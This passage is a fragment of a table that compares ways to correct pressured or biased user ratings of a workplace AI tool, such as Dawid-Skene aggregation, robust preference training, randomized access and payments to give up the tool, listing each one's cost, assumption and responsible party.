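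| Weighting towards voluntary users | Low | Voluntary users share the opinions of similar people who wouldn't choose the tool | Developer |
| Dawid-Skene and similar methods | Several ratings per answer | Raters make mistakes independently | Developer |
| Robust preference training | Low to moderate | Wrong labels are random, or most labels are right | Developer |
| Modelling the bias directly | Identifying the features that attract pressure | The developer can separate pressure from sincere taste | Developer |
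| Randomized access | Some staff go without the tool | Staff keep to the lottery | Employer, with a developer or researcher |
| Optional-use periods | Possibly lower use for a while | Staff believe that use is optional | Employer |
| Payment to give up the tool | Payments | Giving it up carries no penalty at work | Researcher, with the employer's consent |
| Measured outcomes | Checking the work | The outcome reflects quality and is hard to fake | Employer, developer |
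| Removing the incentive | Less pressure to try AI | Staff believe the change | Employer, and partly the developer |
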